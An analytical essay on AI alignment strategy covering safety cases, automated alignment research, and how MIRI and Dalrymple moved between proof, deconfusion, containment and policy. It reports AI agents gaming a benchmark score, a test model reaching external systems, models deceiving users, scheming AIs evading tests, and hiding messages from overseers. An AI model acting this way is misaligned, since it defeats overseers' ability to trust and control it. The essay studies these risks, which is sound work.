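*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case doesn't require any particular method. For example, a case for an AI that helps programmers might claim that it won't steal its company's passwords. Three claims could support this: the passwords are on a computer that the AI can't reach, a monitor checks every command, and tests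 have found no sign that the AI wants the passwords. A machine-checked proof might support the first claim, records from earlier use the second, and only a researcher's judgement the third.

In a safety case, people can see which parts of the argument are weak. A reviewer can accept the proof and reject the judgement. But no program can confirm that the whole argument is sound, so the case depends on its reviewers and on whether they would notice a claim that nobody thought to include.

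The evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose that three tests would each miss a scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues a goal of its own, 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all three depend on the AI being unable to recognise a test, and that there is a 5% chance it can, in which case they all fail. The chance that all three miss the AI is then about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes like overlooking this shared assumption could make an assessment catastrophically overconfident even if each piece of research in it is correct. An AI could simplify the task by picking out the few most important studies, but people would then be relying on its judgement about which studies matter most.

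Companies usually see safety cases as preparation for deployment, which may be too late. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was also tightening its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. An AI that can do this can affect outside systems before its release, so the first critical try could happen in the middle of training. A safety case for continuing a training run would make more sense than one for the finished product, but it would be harder to write because the run will change the system the case describes.

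### Can AI do the conceptual work?

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Doing the same for concepts is harder because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for a definition of "goal" or "manipulation".

The most impressive results so far come from work where progress can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a way to train a small language model, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then kept trying for up to two days. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero overall if it made no progress on one or more of them. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour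 of a stronger model, and a separate program rejected methods that made the small model significantly less capable.

The leading method for each problem also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour per agent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need much guidance once somebody had told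 them what to optimise.

But people had already done the conceptual work. In this study, "deception" meant that a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. That is sensible to measure, but it leaves out misleading people with true statements, which is the problem with Nayebi's truthful agent. No amount of progress on the benchmark would have revealed the omission. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents have nothing to work on if a type of failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

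The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation. The equivalent in conceptual research would be to rewrite an argument until a reviewer accepts it. Testing a method on an unseen benchmark can reveal that its score was due to luck, but it is much less clear how to detect an argument that was accepted by luck.

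Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen without any intent to deceive. If people train an AI on their own judgements of its research, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people are worst at noticing. The AI's mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and its arguments may become too complicated to follow. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the errors, as they eventually did for the aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. In alignment, people might discover an error by deploying a misaligned AI.

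One response is to have AI systems judge each other's arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI systems do this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. The paper defines conceptual questions as ones that people can make progress on by arguing, but that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. "What is a goal?" fits this definition. Since the researchers couldn't grade answers to such questions, they had human experts rate 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, and then had AI models rate the same critiques.

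One of the texts is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The first premise only reports what somebody believes, so it makes no moral claim itself. A tempting but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

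The best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080 when it ranked critiques of the same text, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Models that were better in general were usually better at this too, so current ones would probably do well on the dataset. But extra "thinking" before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this was because companies had trained that thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The experts' ratings lack the certainty of a proof checker, since one person supplied most of them and some subjectivity remains.

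Even so, grading arguments suggests a way to divide the work, because checking an objection to a definition is often much easier than checking the definition itself. The marble in a bowl refuted one definition of "goal", and an AI could search for thousands of such counterexamples, including many that nobody would have thought of. Several of Shimi's precautions would then take much less effort. Surviving the search wouldn't show that a definition is right, though, and an AI trying to protect a bad definition could withhold the best counterexample.

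ARC has taken a different route by replacing the vague aim of having an AI "understand" a network with the measurable aim of estimating the network's behaviour accurately. Anyone can check an estimate against the result of running the network many times. AI systems can then try to improve the estimate, much as Chen and colleagues' agents improved their benchmarks, and *Returning to ARC* advertises for an engineer to automate as much of the research as possible. But people had to decide that accurate estimates are a good stand-in for understanding, and the essay says AI is unlikely to take over such decisions soon. It warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance.

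Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI researchers on projects that finished after the AI's training data ended. The AI would get the notes and code from partway through a project, and people would compare its conclusions with the original team's. This could work well for experiments, but it would be harder for deconfusion, because few deconfusion projects have ended with an answer that everybody accepts.

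## How advocates have moved between the two, 2005 to 2026

MIRI has been looking for answers of that kind for more than twenty years, and its view of what it needs has changed several times. In 2005 Yudkowsky wanted proofs. By 2018 Soares wanted clear concepts, and since 2023 the institute has mostly wanted governments to halt AI development until people understand AI far better. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, spent years designing ways to get useful work out of AI that nobody could trust, but by 2026 he expected much AI to be trustworthy.

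Some of these moves were changes of mind about theory. Others happened because AI was arriving faster than expected, or because governments seemed unlikely to cooperate. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the advocate would go back to the old plan if given twenty more years.

### Provably correct self-modification

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. According to MIRI's strategy update reviewing 2023, he rejected this assumption as completely wrong when he first studied the problem, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

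If intelligence doesn't make an AI moral, something else has to make it good and keep it good while it rewrites itself. In his 2005 mailing list message, Yudkowsky said he wanted a proof for every rewrite, because the small risks of unproved rewrites would add up. He hoped the AI would write these proofs itself, once it could reason at least as well as a human mathematician. He admitted that this was as hard as building a general AI, but said that was already his goal.

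By December 2008 he was asking for more than proofs. In a passage MIRI later quoted, he imagined programmers with "strong insight into intelligence" directly creating a mind that can modify itself in ways that are provably correct, or at least provably non-catastrophic. He called this "the only way I can see to achieve narrow enough targeting".

The early demand already combined conceptual clarity with proof, and the clarity had to come first. Proof has turned out to be the easier part. AI systems now write formal proofs at olympiad level, but nobody has the insight into intelligence that Yudkowsky wanted. The leading AI systems came from training, not from the direct design he described.

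### Muehlhauser's necessity claim

Yudkowsky's wording left people unsure what the proofs were about. In October 2008 he wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. "Friendly" meant, roughly, good for humanity. Muehlhauser's 2013 article was partly an attempt to clear this up. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people often took them to promise certainty. No proof could provide certainty, since the definition of friendliness might leave something out and the proof might contain a mistake.

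Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would give people more confidence in it, not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. He had found no example of Yudkowsky writing "provably friendly". A reader then pointed him to the passages from 2005 and 2008. In October 2014 he added them to the article and acknowledged that they could have contributed to the confusion.

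He still thought proof was necessary: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." He gave no argument for the word "definitely".

Muehlhauser weakened the claim in a footnote. He didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that engineers might verify only the top layer of a system with several layers. A household robot, for example, might have one layer that chooses jobs and others that recognise objects and move its arms. Engineers could prove that the top layer never chooses a job the owner has forbidden, but the robot could still harm a pet if a lower layer mistook it for laundry. On this version of the claim, some proof is necessary, but people would need another reason to trust the rest of the system.

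By 2025 MIRI had reversed its wording. In the online resources for the Yudkowsky and Soares book, the answer to whether we need provably safe AI was "No." This looks like a real change of mind about what proofs are for, since more time would have made proofs easier to produce but would not have restored the earlier claim that an AI without one is certain to fail.

### From the 2014 agenda to deconfusion

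The agent foundations agenda of 2014 still consisted mostly of mathematics, but its theorems had a different purpose. One of its main subjects is what MIRI calls embedded agency. A chess program is outside the board and can't be captured. Now imagine a robot that looks after a house, and whose computer is in the basement. This creates at least four difficulties:

- There is no clear boundary between the robot and its surroundings, since a flood in the basement would also be a flood in its brain.
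- The computer is smaller than the house that contains it, so it can't hold a complete model of the house.
- A good plan depends on what the robot will decide later, so it has to reason about itself.
- Parts of the robot may work against each other, for instance if one part finds that it can get what it was looking for by misleading another.

The usual theories of rational choice assume most of this away. MIRI wanted definitions that would still make sense for such a robot. Soares wrote in 2018 that the aim was to give future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem", so a theorem no longer had to help certify anything.

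MIRI's results may have contributed to this shift. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the most obvious kind of proof-based AI couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself. But Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of that problem, and MIRI didn't return to its earlier demand. By then it was more worried that people didn't understand what they were trying to prove things about.

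The research MIRI began in 2017 was more ambitious than the word "deconfusion" suggests. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted to replace gradient descent, the search process behind today's neural networks, with an equally general method whose results people could understand. The new method didn't have to be fast, and Soares said it wouldn't be classifying images any time soon. If it had worked, it would have reduced the implementation gap, because people could have built a system that their theory described.

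Time pressure had also begun to influence the choice of method. Only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the older research, but MIRI thought good engineers could contribute to the new work. Soares wrote that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the pace of machine learning. But he was optimistic and reported that nobody there expected the research to die soon.

### "Largely failed"

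In December 2020, Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had no replacement and were still looking for plans that might work.

He gave up on a particular research programme but still held that people need a theory. The agent foundations team continued, though MIRI didn't try to expand it. It is hard for outsiders to learn much more from the failure because MIRI had kept the work private by default. They can't tell whether the ideas were wrong, the ideas were right but too difficult, or the researchers ran out of promising things to try. Each explanation would have different implications for anyone considering a similar project.

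Over the next two years MIRI's leaders grew more pessimistic about the whole field. They thought most alignment researchers were avoiding the central difficulties, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

### From research to policy

In 2023, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It said this was mainly because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the leaders had predicted, and in a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general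 intelligence. MIRI would also not have predicted that a US senator would open a forum that year by asking those present for their probability of doom.

This was mostly a response to time and politics. MIRI wanted the halt to last until people's understanding, and their justified confidence in it, had changed drastically, so theory-first alignment remained as a condition for ending the halt. MIRI was now trying to postpone the deadline for the theory, having previously tried to meet it.

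A footnote, however, shows that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humans at their current level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. Even with twenty more years, they would not simply have gone back to the old plan. They wanted people to become smarter first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then work on alignment. If they are right, a halt that only gave today's researchers more time would not be enough. Neither has a way to show how much smarter the researchers would need to be.

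Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the change in priorities. She thought research was still MIRI's main advantage, and the institute could use its experience with agent foundations to develop a theoretical framework for safety standards. She also expected more from persuading scientists and the people who run AI companies than from trying to get regulation within three years.

In 2024 MIRI and its agent foundations team separated. The leadership had considered keeping the team as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against it. This puzzled some supporters, because research into the foundations of agency seemed an obvious use of the time if governments did agree to a pause. But the decision wasn't only about deadlines. A member of MIRI's staff, who thought it was good on balance that the research existed, explained that the leaders no longer had enough hope in this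 particular kind to keep supporting it.

The work has continued with less money and no central organization. A new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only small amounts, and the researchers looked likely to have to apply for grants individually. *Understanding Trust*, which Abram Demski wrote with two colleagues in 2025, returned to the question of when an agent can approve a successor like itself. Other funders have supported related research. ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit, reports that Vanessa Kosoy has funding until about the end of 2027 for her work with CoRAL, a group that studies the mathematics of agents. Some of this money comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and from ARIA, a British agency that set out to fund proofs and is now helping to pay for research close to what MIRI gave up.

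In 2025 and 2026, MIRI has said publicly that almost any route to superhuman AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and that governments should stop its development. Its staff argue that the kind of AI matters little, because it is much easier to make a system that can do extraordinary things than one that also cares about people. They add that neural networks make the problem worse, since nobody designs what goes on inside them.

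Critics complain that this conclusion has stayed the same while AI has changed almost completely, from hand-written programs to networks trained on human writing. This is a reasonable criticism of the diagnosis, which doesn't seem to depend much on how AI turns out. It is less fair to MIRI in general, which has proposed a different remedy about every five years and publicly admitted that one of them failed.

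### Dalrymple's container

Like MIRI, Dalrymple started out assuming that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when he was eight, and held this belief for more than a decade. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss comments he posted on LessWrong around 2012, in which he was "just not worried about AI risk".

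DeepMind's Go programs changed his mind. In his conversation with Vals, he mentions AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol. He explains his reasoning more fully in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he says AlphaGo Zero convinced him. It had learned from no human games, yet it beat the version that had learned from a huge number of them. This suggested that an AI could become extremely good at something dangerous without picking up any human values.

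David Dalrymple spent some time at Oxford trying to work out how to turn wisdom into a score that an AI could train on. He didn't find an answer, and moved to formal methods and containment. In 2022 he published the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. He compares such an AI to uranium, which isn't safe but can produce electricity inside a well-designed reactor. The AI would work in a sealed computer, and people would take out only products that came with proofs.

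Such an AI could still use any freedom its instructions left open, as the one in the water tank example could by always switching the pump off at 45. Dalrymple's solution is to ask only questions with a single right answer, which the engineer can do by adding a requirement. If the pump switches off at *s*, the level stays between *s* − 5 and *s* + 5, so its greatest possible distance from 50 is

|*s* − 50| + 5.

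She asks for the smallest possible value of this, and the only answer is *s* = 50. The AI can give that answer or refuse, but it can't give a different one.

Real designs would need many more tiebreakers. Dalrymple imagines a list of around 50 for something like a face mask, including how smooth it is, so that an AI couldn't engrave a hidden message on it. The AI would have to prove that only one design was best. This would move discretion from the AI to whoever ranks the requirements. If the engineer had ranked low pressure on the tank's walls first, the unique answer would have been 45. People also have to be able to check that the requirements describe what they want. Dalrymple estimates that tasks like this account for 5% to 12% of GDP, but they don't include most of what people would like AI to do.

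The plan also depended on politics. Dalrymple says all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe method and that governments would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power used it or an equivalent. This assumption carried over into the guaranteed safe AI framework of 2024 and into Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme he led at ARIA. As Ammann summarises it, the programme's original thesis was that useful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's work against a specification. Consensus mattered because a gatekeeper used only by careful companies would do little to stop a catastrophe that started elsewhere.

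### The November 2025 pivot

Dalrymple had expected the Open Agency Architecture to take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, thought it would take 30 to 60 years. Even by Dalrymple's estimate, it would be ready between 2027 and 2032, which he now thinks is too late to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but he told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, since ordinary AI models would soon have most of the abilities he needed. One of them asked why they didn't just stop, and he quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set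 aside for the specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof.

He also wanted the tools to be useful sooner and for more purposes. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Software gives engineers quicker feedback than physical machinery, and he expected AI to bring major changes before the slower projects could finish.

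The reason for this shift was that less time was left. ARIA said its conviction in the original vision was unchanged, and AI's progress had made part of the plan easier. Dalrymple even hoped that AI companies would train their models with ARIA's tools, because a model can cheat on tests more easily than it can get a false proof past a proof checker. That is true, but a checker can't stop a model from exploiting a bad specification.

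By July 2026 he also said the political assumption had failed. He cited a Reuters report from late 2025 that China had a large project to build the advanced chip-making machines it couldn't buy from the Dutch company ASML. If Chinese leaders think this might work, he argued, they have less reason to accept a joint slowdown. He still thinks narrower agreements are possible, such as one allowing only approved organisations to use the most capable models.

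Labenz asked whether he still thought the original plan was technically feasible, and he said yes. By "not feasible" he meant politically infeasible. He thinks people would easily agree not to build the AI if everybody believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. He would presumably return to the container approach if he had twenty more years and the world were willing to wait.

### A natural abstraction of good

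Dalrymple's other change concerned language models, and neither deadlines nor governments forced it on him. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". To grok something is to understand it properly, often after a sudden transition. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because of how the world is. Mathematicians in ancient China and Babylon both discovered how to solve quadratic equations, and Dalrymple thinks different minds can discover goodness in the same way.

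He doesn't claim that the models always behave well. A student who has understood calculus can still make mistakes in an exam, but they are different mistakes, and the student is much more likely to improve with practice. He also no longer claims, as he did when he was young, that intelligence always brings goodness. He still thinks AlphaGo Zero shows that intelligence can exist without goodness. But the most efficient way to make a very capable AI turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts first, and he thinks this usually gives an AI a good starting point.

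Part of Dalrymple's evidence comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. He thinks human writing is good on average, so models lean slightly towards good before any further training. Training them only to pass tests can push them the other way, because some ways of passing are deceptive. He blames this for the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar".

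The experiments suggest that bad behaviours are connected inside a model. But the good end of the scale could equally be goodness itself or a summary of what people usually approve of, and the two would look the same in most tests.

Most of his confidence comes from talking to the models. He thinks existing benchmarks measure this kind of goodness badly, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, including him, can judge a new model in about two hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, were the first models that seemed to him to be getting wise. In his conversation with Vals, he put the risk at 5% to 8%, which he called unacceptable. By July he put it below 5%.

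His policy conclusion is almost the opposite of MIRI's. He told Alfour that the world would probably go badly if AI stopped at its current level, because today's models are already useful to criminals and terrorists. He therefore thinks it is now better to let AI keep improving, including by improving itself. By his own account, he would not have said this a year earlier.

### Alfour's objections

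Alfour, who runs projects that aim to slow AI down, doesn't think any human or machine has discovered what Good is. If one had, we could say which constitutions are better, how to raise children, and what somebody with power over everyone else should do. Whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions, as in mathematics. Instead, people reason fairly well about situations close to everyday life and badly about everything else.

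Dalrymple answered that mathematicians could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. He added that people have made moral progress, for example on the rule of law and the treatment of animals, and predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would be gone by 2032. His answer shows that a natural concept can exist before people define it, but it isn't evidence that goodness is such a concept. His prediction can't help anyone decide what to do about AI now, because 2032 is too far away.

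Alfour also pointed out that the models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on how he asks. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive people. He blamed this on how companies train the models to write code, and on instructions that treat the models as adversaries. He may be right, but his theory then allows for both honest and dishonest behaviour, which makes it hard to say what behaviour would count against it.

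Alfour's most damaging objection was to the evidence itself. He argued that somebody who has talked to language models for 1,000 hours is a poor judge of whether they are wise, however intelligent that person is, because people can't spend hundreds of hours with anything without changing. They pick up its associations and tastes, and start to imagine its reaction when they have a new idea. Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said that if he had cared most about keeping his own judgement reliable, he "would have stayed away from LLMs", and that some people should avoid them so that humanity has a check on those who don't. But he thought understanding the models was worth the risk.

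Alfour also thought it was easier for an AI to learn what people believe about goodness than to learn goodness itself. An AI that had learned either would give the same answers on questions where people agree. The answers would differ only where people are wrong, and nobody can grade them there. Dalrymple's two-hour conversations can't solve this problem, because he too has to judge the answers.

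A commenter on the conversation objected that even an AI that understood goodness perfectly might not act on it, and that a group of well-meaning AI systems can still do harm together. Alfour also thinks it is wrong to create an AI far more powerful than people without their consent, even a good one, and irresponsible to bet humanity's future on such an abstract argument.

### Neither deconfusion nor proof

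Dalrymple's claim is a theory of sorts, but it doesn't fit either reading of "theory first". It has no specification of goodness, no world model, and nothing for a checker to check, so it isn't a proof, and he doesn't present it as one. When Alfour said that people shouldn't use language models in critical systems, Dalrymple agreed that they shouldn't, at least "not without requiring them to use formal verification tools".

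Dalrymple's position isn't deconfusion in MIRI's sense either. When Soares explained the term in 2018, he listed remarks from the 1990s that now sound like nonsense. One was that an AI smart enough to kill us would also be smart enough to see that killing us isn't good, "so we'll be fine". Dalrymple's position is more careful, since it depends on how AI companies happen to train their models. But it reaches a similar conclusion, and MIRI would say he has gone back to a confusion it got past around 2003.

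The claim also does poorly when judged as deconfusion. Dalrymple calls his proposal "alignment with awakening", "bodhisattva AI" and several other names, and says that "These are not technical terms." When Alfour asked what structure goodness has, Dalrymple described a four-phase cycle in which a mind relaxes its preferences so that it can take in information, absorbs the information, commits to a plan, and acts. He compared this to the Carnot cycle of an ideal heat engine. He has a more detailed version, but at this level of detail the description also fits a mind pursuing harmful goals.

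Deconfusion is supposed to help people understand something. In Dalrymple's account, the models have reached that understanding, but most humans, including himself, haven't fully caught up. If he is right, an AI might behave well on a first critical try even though nobody could explain why. People would have been lucky in how they trained it, and theory-first alignment is meant to avoid relying on luck.

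He also means something different by success. He told Vals that humans should not aim to keep control of the distant future, and that what is good doesn't ultimately depend on human values. He expects people to agree if they think about it long enough. An AI that was good in his sense might do things its builders and users would reject, so it might not be aligned as most researchers use the word.

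Proof still has a role in Dalrymple's plans, but a smaller one. He thinks that dangerous AI systems are now unavoidable, and hopes that good ones will form a coalition against them. The members would need to prove to each other that the software they share is secure. Labenz worried about models that betray their users once in a thousand tasks, and Dalrymple replied that the rest of the group could outvote them. Suppose 20 systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of turning bad on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority turns bad on the same day is about 2 in 10<sup>28</sup>. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance each day that a shared flaw turns all of them bad, the chance of that happening within a year is about 3.6%. Dalrymple wants the members to have different instructions and preferably different parameters, which should reduce the risk of shared flaws.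 But companies train their models on much of the same writing, and his own theory implies that the models all learn the same concept of goodness from it.

### ARIA after Dalrymple

Dalrymple left ARIA in April 2026, when he announced "Alignment with Awakening", and Ammann took over the programme. Her thesis of May 2026 doesn't rely on his claims about goodness. She attributes the changes since 2024 to the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA now aims to improve "societal resilience" by helping people build software and infrastructure that is hard to attack.

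This is a much weaker response to the first critical try, because a verified firewall protects one of the things a dangerous AI might attack, whereas a gatekeeper would have stood between the AI and the world. A company can also deploy the AI without using any of ARIA's tools. Ammann leaves open whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. If they don't, people might also lose the models' help with writing proofs, which her programme depends on.

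However, the programme has become more ambitious about theory. Engineers describe a power grid with differential equations, its software with code, and its demand with probabilities, but have no good way to combine these in one proof. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that would let them do so. She compares it to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of most modern databases. Dalrymple said in July that a document of several hundred pages would set out the theory, and that the first useful tools should be ready at the end of 2027, when the programme finishes.

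Developing that language requires some deconfusion, though about models of the world rather than agents. Engineers can also try the language on a real power grid and see whether it helps, an advantage that MIRI's work lacked.

Ammann has also taken up a problem that Dickson raised, which is that anyone who receives a verified component needs a reason to believe the proof is about that component and not another. The programme is funding research on this and on how groups of people who disagree could decide what risks a specification should allow. These questions are as much about institutions as about mathematics, and the 2024 plan for gatekeepers would also have required answers to them.

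Dalrymple's best-known co-authors on the 2024 framework have not shared his move towards optimism. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would estimate the chance that another AI's action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. This design keeps a quantitative check but gives up formal proof for now. That October, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Bengio and Stuart Russell, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The condition is close to the one MIRI had attached to its proposed halt two years earlier, and it does not specify whether scientists should reach that consensus through clearer concepts, through proofs, or in some other way.
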